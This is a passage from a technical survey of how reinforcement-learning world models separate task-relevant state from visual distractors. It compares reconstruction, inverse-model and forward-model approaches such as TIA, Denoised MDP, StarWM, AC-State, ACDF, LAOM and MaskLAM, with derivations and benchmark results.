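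Both branches are trained on the reconstruction error of the blended image, and the task branch is also trained to predict the reward. An extra network is trained to predict the reward from the distractor state $s^-_t$, while the distractor branch is trained to make that prediction fail. The distractor branch must also reconstruct the whole image on its own, because otherwise it could meet every requirement while encoding nothing. The policy takes only the task state $s^+_t$ as input.

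The three-patch scene helps explain why this can work. The blended error is the same whichever branch encodes a patch, so it cannot sort the patches between branches. Predicting the reward puts the robot in $s^+$, and requiring $s^-$ to redraw the image by itself puts the background and moving distractor in $s^-$. Encoding them again in $s^+$ would not reduce the pixel error and would add a second penalty. Encoding the robot's nine pixels in $s^-$ would also reduce the error of that branch's own reconstruction, so the loss that hides the reward from $s^-$ has to be strong enough to keep the robot out.

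That balance is delicate. Early in training, a random policy earns few rewards, so there is little reward information for the distractor branch to exclude. The branch can then reconstruct the whole image, including the robot, and the policy performs no better than chance. If the distractor branch instead captures nothing, TIA becomes a smaller Dreamer. Fu and colleagues tuned the weights for each control task and varied the weight on the distractor branch's own reconstruction from 0.25 to 2.5. A single setting worked for all their Atari games.

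The main TIA experiment placed greyscale driving videos behind simulated bodies. With equal total parameter counts, TIA's average return over five runs was higher than Dreamer's on all three main tasks: 596 against 184 on Hopper Stand, 625 against 520 on Walker Run and 557 against 326 on Cheetah Run. The runs varied widely, and only the Hopper difference was significant at the 5% level (the other p-values were 0.052 and 0.061). TIA also did better than DreamerV2 on a set of six Atari games, but it had 32 million parameters to DreamerV2's 20 million in that comparison.

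Hiding the reward from a branch does not guarantee that the branch holds only distractors. Wang and colleagues point to Reacher, a task in which the reward depends on the distance between an arm and a randomly placed target. The arm's position alone reveals little about that distance, so the distractor branch can encode the arm without revealing the reward. The policy then lacks information it needs about the arm. The mask can put a moving figure in front of a video, but it cannot represent a shaking camera, which moves the figure and the background together.

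### Sorting the latent by control and reward

Wang and colleagues replaced the mask and the hidden reward with rules about what may influence what. Their model, the Denoised MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards), splits the latent into three parts, called $x$, $y$ and $u$ here:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t), \qquad p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t), \qquad p(u_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}, u_t, a_t)$$

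$$R_t = R_x(x_t) + R_y(y_t)$$

Actions influence $x$ but not $y$. The third part, $u$, may depend on everything but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. In the curtain example, the curtain belongs in $x$, the weather and the plane in $y$, and the frightened bird in $u$. All three parts help the decoder redraw the image, and the policy reads only $x$. A traffic light's effect on the reward does not fit the sum above, so $x$ has to include it. (*CF-JEPA* makes a related split without a decoder.)

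These rules still permit a useless solution in which $x$ holds the entire scene. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the $x$ that contains the least information about the images while the whole model still fits the data. They add $c$ times that information to the loss. The divergence between the encoder's estimate of $x$ and the model's prediction of it gives an upper bound on the information, so the addition amounts to raising the weight on $\mathrm{KL}_x$ from 1 to $1 + c$. In the form they use for training, the loss is

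$$L_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_u\big), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

where $L_{\text{recon}}$ covers the image and the reward. With $\beta = 0.125$, the value in their robot-desk experiment, a nat of information costs eight times as much in $x$ as in $y$.

In the three-patch scene, this difference in penalties puts the background and the moving distractor in $y$, because $x$ predicts them no better than $y$ does. Once $x$ holds the robot's brightness, however, it can predict the next value exactly, because it also receives the action. If $y$ held the brightness instead, it could not predict the action's effect and would incur a penalty at every step. Over a long enough sequence, the total penalty is lower with the robot in $x$, unless $\beta$ is so small that unpredicted changes in $y$ are barely penalized.

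Wang and colleagues tested the model on three control tasks (Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy), with five runs each. Each method had about 7.5 million parameters. The table gives average returns.

| Scene | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video that also disturbs a sensor used for the reward | 212 | 261 | 563 |
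| Video and a shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

The Denoised MDP scores much higher than Dreamer in every scene with video. Its advantage over TIA depends partly on how the policy learns. With another standard algorithm trained on the same kind of latents, TIA scored 318 under plain video and the Denoised MDP scored 310. With the shaking camera, CURL scored 390, higher than all three. CURL has no decoder and trains on randomly cropped images. Cropping resembles the camera's movement, so this training in effect prepared CURL for the shaking.

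A second experiment put a robot arm at a desk in front of a large television, with flickering lights and an unsteady camera. Pressing a green button tinted the television green, which earned reward. The $x$ part encoded the arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the screen. The $y$ part encoded the programme on the screen, the lighting and the camera movement, whereas TIA's distractor branch captured nothing.

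These experiments used a simpler version without $u$, because the full model took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. They therefore test whether the method can remove exogenous content, and give little evidence about whether it can remove things like the bird, which the agent affects but which is irrelevant to its task.

Both TIA and the Denoised MDP depend on reward to separate what the policy needs from the background. Fu and colleagues expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse. Sorting by reward also removes part of the reason for keeping a decoder, because if the task changes, the details the policy now needs may be in the part of the latent it cannot read.

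### Reconstructing what the agent attends to

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) divides the image before the encoder compresses it into a single vector. Its model, StarWM, uses an intermediate layer of DreamerV3's encoder, which represents the image as an 8 by 8 grid of cells. Four attention maps select cells, and only the selected features enter the recurrent network. A small variational autoencoder compresses the full image into another 128 numbers, which help reconstruct the unselected regions but which the policy does not receive.

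Two losses train the attention maps. One comes from an inverse model that receives only the selected features, and this loss favours regions that the action changes. The other is a contrastive loss that makes the selected features of consecutive images similar and those of randomly paired images different. It favours anything stable over time. Stop-gradients prevent the pixel error from changing the attention maps, but the pixel error still trains the encoder and determines how much detail the latent holds about the selected regions.

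The separation matters a great deal when the background is busy. On Walker Walk with random video frames, StarWM's return was 873. It fell to 181 when the pixel error and Dreamer's other losses also trained the attention, and in a similar test on Cheetah Run the attention spread almost evenly over the image. When only Dreamer's latent-prediction losses trained the attention, without the inverse or contrastive loss, the Walker return was 135.

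Zhang and colleagues tested what the latent contains using a scene called NoisyShape. A coloured shape covers 1% to 21% of the image, in front of a random video frame. Actions change the shape's colour, size and form, while its position changes at random. Probes recovered the form from DreamerV3's latent 69% of the time, but only 29% after 15 imagined steps, where guessing would give 25%. For StarWM the figures were 99.9% and 99.6%. Even on a white background, where the random position was the only distraction, DreamerV3's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 68% over 15 imagined steps. Unpredictable content can therefore damage imagined sequences even when the encoder captures the form almost perfectly.

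StarWM's latent kept almost no information about the shape's position when that position was random. When the shape moved predictably, the latent did encode its position, so the architecture can represent location. But NoisyShape has no meaningful reward, and its relevant information is by definition what the actions change, so it cannot test whether attention finds something the agent needs but doesn't control.

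For that, control tasks are more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran six of them with colour videos that covered the ground as well as the background, either played in order or with the frames shuffled. StarWM-R is a version whose attention also learns from reward. Averaging each method's returns over the six tasks gives:

| Background | DreamerV3 | Denoised MDP | R2-Dreamer | StarWM | StarWM-R |
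|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 165 | 96 | 574 | 437 | 538 |
| Shuffled frames | 247 | 109 | 140 | 472 | 542 |

Without distractors, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and StarWM 794. Only StarWM and StarWM-R did well under both kinds of video, although R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, did best when the video played in order. Each result comes from three runs.

The Denoised MDP did worse than DreamerV3 here, although it beat the original Dreamer by a wide margin in its own paper. The backgrounds were harder, the Dreamer version was newer, and Zhang and colleagues used the method's default settings. Any of these could explain the reversal, which suggests that the earlier advantage depended on conditions a user may not be able to reproduce.

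StarWM's default attention also drops things that plain reconstruction keeps. In Reacher, the target stays still and the arm cannot move it, so it provides no training signal for the inverse model. The contrastive loss can still select the target, because it stays constant within an episode and differs between episodes. This worked with shuffled frames, where StarWM scored 690 and DreamerV3 450. But a video played in order also identifies the episode, and the attention shifted to it. StarWM's return fell to 391, while DreamerV3 reached 881. Adding reward raised the return to 789 for StarWM-R. StarWM also has trouble with small objects, because each grid cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. Halving the width and height of the walker's body cut StarWM's return with shuffled frames from about 850 to 350.

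### The price of drawing the background

TIA and the Denoised MDP use a large part of their latent to encode content that the policy never uses, and they also learn to predict how that content changes. In the control experiments, Fu and colleagues gave half of TIA's parameters to the distractor branch. StarWM avoids some of this extra modeling because its background autoencoder reconstructs only the current image, without a forward model. TIA's reward-hiding loss also makes it harder to train. Wang and colleagues report that TIA took about 1.5 times as long as their method, and that its runs sometimes collapsed when this loss spiked.

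The decoder takes computing time, though less than some comparisons suggest. For three runs sharing one graphics processor on ordered video, Zhang and colleagues report 94 hours for StarWM, 104 for DreamerV3 and 26 for R2-Dreamer. The Denoised MDP also has a decoder but took 37 hours, so differences in software and model design must account for much of the gap. Morihira and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because both agents are written in the same code. A million steps of Walker Walk took 7.0 hours with Dreamer's decoder and 4.4 hours with their replacement.

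## What inverse models keep, and the conditions for it

An inverse model predicts the action, so the number of pixels an object covers does not enter its loss. Pathak and colleagues based their informal argument about the moving leaves on this. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) puts the argument in a formal setting, where inverse models can leave out exogenous content, but only if the data meet certain conditions. A one-step model can also lose controllable content.

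### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni and colleagues call their setting the exogenous block MDP. It splits the true state of the environment into an endogenous part $s$ and an exogenous part $e$, which change independently once the agent has chosen its action:

$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\,T_e(e' \mid e)$$

The starting values of $s$ and $e$ are also independent. "Block" refers to the assumption that no two states produce the same image, so a single image determines both $s$ and $e$. For example, when an agent walks past a pond, its position on the path belongs to $s$, while the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight belong to $e$. The exogenous part, $e$, can take any number of values and follow any pattern of its own.

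Under the formula, $s$ includes some things that the agent cannot move. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) counts an obstacle in front of a robot arm as part of the endogenous state, because the obstacle changes what the arm's actions do. A traffic light does not change how a car responds to its pedals, so it belongs to $e$, even though the driver needs to see it.

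### Why the exogenous part cancels

Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ sees $o$, takes action $a$ and then sees $o'$. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction of the action from the two images is

$$P(a \mid o, o') = \frac{P(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi(a \mid o)}{\sum_b P(o' \mid o, b)\,\pi(b \mid o)}$$

where $b$ runs over all the actions. The split into $s$ and $e$ gives

$$P(o' \mid o, a) = q(o' \mid s', e')\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,T_e(e' \mid e)$$

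where $q$ is the probability that the state $(s', e')$ produces exactly this image. Neither $q$ nor $T_e$ contains the action, so both appear unchanged in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and they cancel. If the policy also ignores the exogenous part, so that $\pi(a \mid o) = \pi(a \mid s)$, what remains is

$$P(a \mid o, o') = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b T(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

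The result no longer depends on the ducks, so an encoder that outputs only $s$ can predict the action as well as one that outputs the whole image. The same argument works for images $k$ steps apart, provided the policy does not depend on $e$ at any step in between.

In the three-patch scene, the robot's brightness follows $r' = 0.8r + 0.6a$, so

$$a = \frac{r' - 0.8r}{0.6}$$

and a latent of one number, $r$, brings the inverse loss to zero. The autoencoder needed three numbers before it encoded the robot at all.

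### What the loss permits

The proof shows that an inverse model can reach its minimum loss without encoding distractors, but not that training will remove them. As Lamb and colleagues point out, an encoder that passes on the whole image unchanged also reaches the minimum. In the three-patch scene, a three-number latent that encodes all the patches has an inverse loss of zero, the same as a latent that encodes only the robot.

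A small latent has to leave something out, and the inverse loss then treats the two distractors very differently. Take a latent of one number, with weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The best linear inverse model has a loss of

$$L_{\text{inv}} = 1 - \frac{0.36\,w_r^2}{1 - (0.8\,w_r^2 + w_b^2)^2}$$

where a loss of 1 means that the latent says nothing about the action.

| What the single number encodes | Share of the robot's variance a linear probe explains | Inverse loss |
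|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 1 | 0 |
| Robot and moving distractor equally | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Robot and background equally | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Background, with 1% of the variance from the robot | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Background only | 0 | 1 |

The moving distractor changes between the two images and hides the effect of the action. The background is the same in both, so the inverse model can subtract it and infer the action from whatever is left, however faint. A latent that is almost entirely background can therefore have a low inverse loss, but only if the subtraction is exact. Even a little noise in the latent would mask a faint robot signal, which is one reason noisy or coarse latents help.

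Removing distractors reliably requires a bottleneck or a second loss. In their theory, Lamb and colleagues choose the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among all those that reach the minimum loss. In practice, they add noise to the latent, penalise the information that gets through, and then replace the result with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) instead penalises the absolute values of the latent's components.

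### A ring of nine cells

A bottleneck that removes everything the loss does not require can remove too much, because predicting a single step often requires less than all of $s$. For example, an agent might move left, move right or stay in a ring of nine cells numbered 0 to 8, with an encoder that outputs only the cell number modulo 3. Moving right adds 1 to this output (modulo 3), moving left subtracts 1, and staying leaves it unchanged. These three changes are always distinguishable, so the inverse model can recover every action. But cells 0, 3 and 6 have the same latent, so an agent that needs to reach cell 3 cannot tell from the latent whether it is there.

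The bottleneck makes this worse, since three outputs are fewer than nine. Efroni and colleagues call the failure over-abstraction. The encoder filters out the exogenous part of the state, as intended, but also removes some of the endogenous part.

Training the model to also predict the first action from states two steps apart fixes the merging on the ring. If the agent ends up two cells to the right of where it started, it must have moved right first. If it ends up one cell to the left, it either moved left and then stayed, or stayed and then moved left. These two outcomes have the same remainder, so the merged latent can't distinguish them. When the agent picks its actions at random, all three first actions are equally likely given the merged latent, whatever the two-step outcome, so predicting from it is no better than guessing. Knowing the true position removes 39% of the uncertainty about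 the first action. Checking the other distances shows that one-step and two-step predictions together separate every pair of cells on this ring.

### PPE and AC-State

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts whole action sequences. It builds up a list of sequences, one for each endogenous state the agent can reach, and at each time step does the following:

1. Extend every sequence on the list by every possible action.
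2. Run many episodes, each following one of the extended sequences at random, and record the final image.
3. Train a classifier to tell from the final image which sequence the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two sequences nearly the same probability on average, conclude that they lead to the same endogenous state and delete one of them.

The agent follows each sequence without looking at the images, so the ducks behave the same way on average for every sequence, and they cancel as before. Two sequences that end in the same $s$ are equally likely given any image. If they end in different states, the image rules one of them out.

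With $S$ endogenous states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, PPE finds a sequence for every reachable state with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of episodes of order

$$S^2 A^2 H \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,S A H}{\delta}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of classifiers the learner can choose from. Neither the size of the image nor the number of exogenous states appears directly. In return, the theorem assumes that every episode begins in nearly the same endogenous state, that actions have nearly deterministic effects, and that the set of classifiers includes the ideal one.

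Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock" in which only one of ten actions at each step leads towards the full reward, with random exogenous bits added to the observation. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an exploration bonus solved only the two shortest, and a one-step inverse model solved none within 500,000 episodes. The one-step model identified states poorly even without the exogenous bits, because it confused states that differed in a controllable way. Adding the bits reduced its accuracy only slightly. In a 7 by 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the picture, PPE wrongly merged no sequences once it had 200,000 episodes per time step.

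Few real robots can restart from the same position hundreds of thousands of times. AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, learns from one continuous run. It predicts the first action on the way to an image $k$ steps later:

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\ln P(a_t \mid f(o_t), f(o_{t+k}), k)$$

where $k$ is random between 1 and a horizon $K$. Only the first action matters, and the agent can act at random afterwards.

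The cancellation argument shows that $s$ is enough to minimise the loss. Lamb and colleagues then argue that no encoder with fewer distinct outputs can minimise it if $K$ is at least $D$, the largest number of steps on any shortest route from one endogenous state to another. Together with a bottleneck, these two claims would mean that the encoder outputs exactly $s$.

The proof assumes finitely many endogenous states, deterministic effects of actions, and a data-collecting policy that visits every state and ignores the exogenous part. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions exclude continuous control and irreversible events, such as a robot getting stuck, and that arms with many joints have too many combinations of positions.

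The main experiment used a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions for six hours. The distractors were a television playing a video at double speed, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, toy drinking birds, and people walking past in the background. The table shows how accurately a probe identified the arm's position, and the error in the transitions between the learned states.

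| Training | Position accuracy (%) | Transition error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8 | 82.2 |
| Prediction of the next image | 21.3 | 76.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8 | 16.6 |
| AC-State | 99.8 | 0.5 |

Decoders trained on the frozen latents showed that both inverse models had discarded information about the television and the lights. This is strong evidence for the contrast with reconstruction, at least for a robot with nine positions. The one-step model also merged three positions in the middle of the grid, the same error that Lamb and colleagues had derived theoretically.

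The bottleneck needs some spare capacity. Lamb and colleagues varied the size of the codebook in a simulated world of nine mazes shown side by side, where the agent controlled a figure in only one. The agent's maze had 68 positions. With 50 codebook entries, the agent explored 81% of them and the learned transitions had an error of 25%. With 80 entries, it explored all of them and the learned transitions had no error.

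### Loops that defeat the multi-step loss

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two gaps in the AC-State guarantee, one of which concerns the horizon. Their example of this gap has four states that form a two-step loop and a three-step loop with a shared starting state. The agent chooses a loop at the start, and its actions have no effect until it returns.

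A horizon of three is too short here, even though the longest shortest route between two states has length $D = 3$. Within three steps of the start, the agent can be at the second stop of the long loop only after two steps, and at the only stop of the short loop only after one or three. Because the inverse model is given the delay, the encoder doesn't have to distinguish the two stops. After four steps the agent could be at either stop, and the two stops imply opposite first choices, so the encoder has to distinguish them. Levine and colleagues prove that a horizon of $2D^2 + D$ always suffices when such a delay exists, and they construct environments in which any horizon below roughly $D^2/2$ fails.

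Sometimes no such delay exists, for example when both loops take three steps. The agent can then be at the first stop of a loop only after 1, 4, 7, ... steps, and at the second only after 2, 5, 8, ... steps. The multi-step loss therefore lets the encoder merge the two stops of each loop at any horizon. The merged latent records which loop the agent is in, but not whether the next step leads back to the start.

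Levine and colleagues' remedy, ACDF, adds a forward model that predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. When the stops are merged, the next latent is sometimes the same loop and sometimes the start, so the forward loss is high, and separating the stops reduces it. They prove that any encoder that minimises the combined loss captures the controllable dynamics correctly. On a maze with periodic dynamics, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF in 19. On the ordinary mazes, both succeeded in all 20.

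They describe these failures as edge cases. The original horizon $D$ is sufficient if the agent can stay put in at least one state, so it works for the nine-cell ring but may not for a ring without the "stay" action. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the weakness of one-step models with a cycle of six states and two actions, forward and back, in which these models merge opposite states. Multi-step prediction still merges them, because the agent alternates between odd and even cells and the delay already reveals which it will be on. This merger is legitimate by Levine and colleagues' definition, because the alternation happens whatever the agent does and so counts as exogenous. However, an agent that has to find one particular cell would still need to track whether it is on an odd or even cell.

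### Obstacles several steps away

Rudolph and colleagues raise a more practical objection, which is that a one-step inverse model is short-sighted. When the agent stands next to a wall, moving towards it and staying still have the same result, so the latent must encode the wall for the model to give each action the right probability. Two steps further back, the wall has no effect on the next move, so the latent can omit it.

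Longer horizons are of limited help when the data come from random actions. In a long corridor with the actions left, right and stay, knowing the agent's position after two steps removes 39% of the uncertainty about its first action. Knowing its position after ten steps removes only about 5%, because the nine later random moves obscure the first action's effect. The training signal for distant obstacles is therefore weak. Data from purposeful behaviour would provide a stronger signal, but the policy would then be more likely to react to the scenery.

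Their alternative, action-bisimulation, builds long-range information out of one-step information. It begins with a one-step inverse encoder $\psi$ and defines a distance between two observations:

$$d(o_i, o_j) = (1-c)\,\lVert\psi(o_i) - \psi(o_j)\rVert_1 + c\;\mathbb{E}_a\,W(o_i, o_j, a)$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the predicted next latents after the same action $a$, averaged over random actions, and $c$ is between 0 and 1. Two situations are close if they offer the same immediate control and the same action leads to situations that are also close. The effect of a wall spreads backwards from the cells next to it and is multiplied by about $c$ at each step. A second encoder then learns latents whose distances match $d$.

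Policies that started from the action-bisimulation encoder learned faster than those that started from one-step or multi-step inverse models, a variational autoencoder or contrastive learning. This held in a grid world, two simulated point mazes (one with video as its background) and a photorealistic house simulator. The gap widened when video replaced the background. Adding an obstacle far from the agent changed the action-bisimulation latent but left the one-step inverse model's latent almost unchanged.

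Action-bisimulation still cannot distinguish cells 0, 3 and 6 of the ring if $\psi$ gives them the same output. Every action takes them to cells that again share an output, so the distance between them stays at zero. A landmark that affects movement, such as a wall between two cells, would let the method distinguish them. Rudolph and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its reliance on the one-step model.

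One of their results appears to conflict with the cancellation argument. With video playing behind the maze, the multi-step inverse model they tested gave similar representations to images with similar backgrounds. They suspect that correlation between successive video frames is the cause, but say this needs more investigation. Memorisation is another possible explanation. The theorem covers the best predictor given unlimited data, but with a finite dataset, the network may use a video frame to identify a particular moment in the training data and output the memorised action.

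### Testing the assumptions

An inverse model can learn only from effects that appear in the images, and it does not need all of them. When an arm pushes a block, the arm's movement may identify the action completely, in which case the model can minimize the one-step loss without encoding the block. A longer horizon can require encoding the block, because once the arm has returned to its old position, the action can no longer be inferred from the arm but can be inferred from the block's displacement.

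ACF, the method in *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026), compares what follows each action with what follows from doing nothing, and uses the difference to assign each controllable quantity its own part of the latent. The paper's example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The proof explicitly requires that, for every such quantity, some action has a visible effect that differs sufficiently from what would have happened anyway. The agent must also have a "do nothing" action, which a falling robot or a moving car does not really have.

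The cancellation fails if the policy that collected the data reacts to the distractor $e$, because $\pi(a \mid o)$ then brings $e$ back into the formula. This does no harm when the movement identifies the action exactly, as in the three-patch scene, where $r$ and $r'$ determine $a$ regardless of why the agent chose it.

That changes when the robot's motion is noisy. Suppose the robot follows $r' = 0.8r + 0.36a + 0.48n$, where $n$ is a random disturbance with variance 1, and the policy mostly copies the moving distractor, with $a = 0.8d + 0.6\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is also random with variance 1. The inverse loss is then 0.64 for a latent that encodes only the robot and 0.36 for one that encodes only the distractor. Encoding both lowers the loss to 0.30. If the latent had room for only one number, training would favour the distractor over the robot.

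Random actions avoid this problem, as do PPE's fixed sequences. AC-State can also collect data by using its own latents to plan towards rarely visited states, but Lamb and colleagues note that exogenous content may then influence the plan if the encoder is imperfect. ACF estimates the data-collecting policy and corrects for how much that policy favours each action over doing nothing. Data from human experts need the most care because people react to much of what they see, though this can help when what they react to is relevant.

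**Distractors correlated with actions.** If the agent's action causes a distractor to change, as when moving a curtain frightens a bird, the distractor is part of the endogenous state and, under the theory, should be kept. Inverse models have no way to discard controllable things that are irrelevant to the task. The encoder can even keep these and drop relevant ones. For example, if the screen shows which button the agent has just pressed, the encoder can bring the one-step loss to zero by encoding only the display and leaving out the robot. After several steps, the display shows a later button press than the one being predicted, so minimizing a multi-step loss still requires encoding the robot.

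Under partial observability, one image does not determine the state, so the encoder has to combine several, which creates a new shortcut. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) studies encoders that receive a history of images in a POMDP, an MDP that the agent observes only partly. If the later latent summarises everything up to time $t+k$, it already includes the images at $t$ and $t+1$. The network can infer each action as it happens, store it in the latent and read it out later. The multi-step task then reduces to the one-step task and has the same limitations. If the history also includes the past actions, the network can predict them perfectly without the latent containing any information about the state.

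Wu and colleagues prevent this by leaving a gap between the inputs of two encoders. One encoder receives the images and actions up to time $t$. The other, which is discarded after training, receives only those from time $t+k$ onwards. The guarantee for AC-State then still holds if a short stretch of the past is enough to determine the state, and a short stretch of the future is also enough by itself. The common practice of stacking a few recent frames can cause the same problem, because at short delays the later stack may contain the image that reveals the action.

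### Video without recorded actions

All of this assumes that somebody recorded the actions, and most video comes without them. Latent action models have to infer them. LAPO, the basis of many such models, uses an inverse model to compress two successive images into a short vector $u_t$, the latent action, and a forward model to rebuild the second image from the first:

$$L_{\text{LAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(o_t, u_t) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

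Despite the inverse model, the target is again an image. In the three-patch scene, the forward model can copy the still background from the first image, so the background adds no error. It can also predict most of the robot's brightness. It cannot predict the action's effect, which has a variance of $9 \times 0.36 = 3.24$, or the moving distractor, which has a variance of 400. If $u_t$ holds one number, encoding the robot's action leaves an error of 400 and encoding the distractor's next brightness leaves 3.24, so the model learns the distractor's motion as its "action".

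*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for linear models. If exogenous changes affect the observation in every direction, no latent action that minimises the loss can be independent of them. The amount of exogenous variation is how often the exogenous state changes multiplied by how strongly the observation responds. Users can rarely control how often the state changes, but an encoder that responds less to the background reduces the strength of the response.

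They also demonstrated the leak on robot videos. They gave a trained model a frame of one robot, followed by a next frame in which a second robot made the same movement. The forward model drew something close to the second robot, whereas it would have drawn the first if the latent action had encoded only the movement. Its output was 7.3 decibels worse than normal reconstructions when compared with the first robot's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the second's.

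Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how distractors affect control. They recorded four simulated bodies with video backgrounds, changing colours and a shaking camera, and found that LAPO did worse than imitating only the few trajectories that had action labels. Their improved version, LAOM, infers latent actions over up to ten steps, predicts latents instead of pixels, trains on randomly shifted and rotated images, and enlarges the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. These changes made the latent actions eight times better, as measured by the error of a linear probe for the true action.

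Enlarging the latent action goes against the usual advice to keep a bottleneck narrow. A narrow bottleneck removes distractors when the model is trained on recorded actions, because the loss can be minimised without them. But if the target is a reconstruction, distractors fill the latent action first, so it must be large to hold the true action as well. A policy that imitates these latent actions must then predict thousands of numbers that mostly describe the background. LAOM at best doubled LAPO's performance and did only slightly better than imitation from the labelled trajectories.

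True action labels helped much more. Nikulin and colleagues also trained the model to predict the recorded action from the latent action on about 2.5% of the data. Average performance rose more than fourfold, to 44% of what imitation achieves when every action has a label. The labels also made compact latent actions workable. Cutting latent actions from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. Nikulin and colleagues relate this to a 2024 theoretical result by Misra and colleagues, who showed that when exogenous noise is correlated over time, learning the endogenous state from video alone can take exponentially more data than learning it from video with actions.

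In the same experiments, decoders trained on LAOM's image features could reconstruct the background, with or without the extra labels. Decoders trained on the features of a multi-step inverse model, itself trained on true actions, recovered neither the background video nor the colour of the agent's body. The few labels therefore improved LAOM's latent action without removing the background from its image features. But inverse models trained only on small labelled sets predicted actions less accurately than supervised LAOM when the background videos were new.

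Knowing where the agent is in the image can partly replace action labels. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) keeps LAPO's pixel loss but counts only the agent's pixels. A general-purpose segmentation network finds those pixels after the user draws a box around the agent in the first frame. In the three-patch scene, this removes the 400 from the comparison and leaves only the action worth encoding.

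They tested the method, MaskLAM, on the same four simulated bodies with moving backgrounds, but with fewer background videos than Nikulin and colleagues used. The table gives the probe's error in predicting the true action, and the return as a percentage of an expert's.

| Method | Probe error | Return |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| MaskLAM, masks from the segmentation network | 0.23 | 0.36 |
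| MaskLAM, exact masks from the simulator | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| LAOM with 128,000 action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 |

On ten robot-arm tasks with video backgrounds, MaskLAM with exact masks succeeded 84% as often as the expert, compared with 78% for LAOM with labels and 64% for LAPO. The user draws the box to indicate what is controllable, information that recorded actions would otherwise provide. A cup that the arm pushes lies outside the mask, so errors in predicting the cup do not count. The inverse and forward models still receive the whole image, so they can use the cup where it helps explain how the arm moves.

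## What forward models keep, and why a still background can win

Forward models that predict the next image and those that predict the next latent keep different things, and neither kind reliably keeps the agent.

### Predicting the next image

Like an autoencoder, a model that predicts the next image is trained to match pixels, so large, high-contrast content still dominates the error. But the model computes its latent from the current image, so encoding something helps only if its current value helps predict the next image. The table shows how much encoding each patch of the three-patch scene reduces the error.

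| Patch | Autoencoder | Prediction of the next image |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving distractor | 400 | 0 |
| Robot | 9 | 5.76 |

The distractor's brightness is drawn independently at each step, so its current value doesn't help predict the next one. The robot's current brightness explains 64% of the variance in its next brightness, and the action explains the rest. A forward model with a two-number latent would therefore encode the background and the robot, whereas an autoencoder with the same size latent would encode the background and the distractor. With only one number, the forward model would encode the background, which outweighs the robot by a factor of nearly 870.

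Researchers call content like the moving distractor a "noisy TV", after a screen of random static. The name comes from work on curiosity, where an agent rewarded for prediction errors may watch the static forever. Training the latent to minimize prediction error instead favors leaving the static out, because encoding it doesn't reduce the error.

This works only if the model predicts the image before seeing it. Dreamer's latent already includes information from the image the decoder has to reconstruct, so encoding static does lower its error. The same is true of LAPO, whose latent action comes from both images. Fechner and colleagues inspected the images from LAPO's forward model and found that it reproduced the background video and camera shake as faithfully as it did the agent.

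A television showing a film is also harder to exclude than one showing static, because a film's consecutive frames are similar. If the distractor's current brightness explained half the variance of its next brightness, encoding it would reduce the error by 200 units, about 35 times as much as encoding the robot would.

### Predicting the next latent without collapse

A model that predicts the next latent can lower its loss, $L_{\text{lat}}$, by shrinking its latents, so it needs something to prevent this collapse. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this loss alone in three simple video games. Probes of its latents did about as badly as guessing on almost everything. The colour of the sky in one game was a partial exception.

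There are several common guards against collapse:

- **Variance and covariance terms.** VICReg, a method first developed for photographs, adds a penalty whenever a latent number varies too little across a batch of images. A second penalty discourages correlations between the numbers, which could otherwise all be copies of one another.
- **SIGReg.** This is the second term in LeWorldModel's loss. Maes and colleagues project a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalise each projection for departing from a bell curve. If every possible projection has the right bell curve, the latents as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions.
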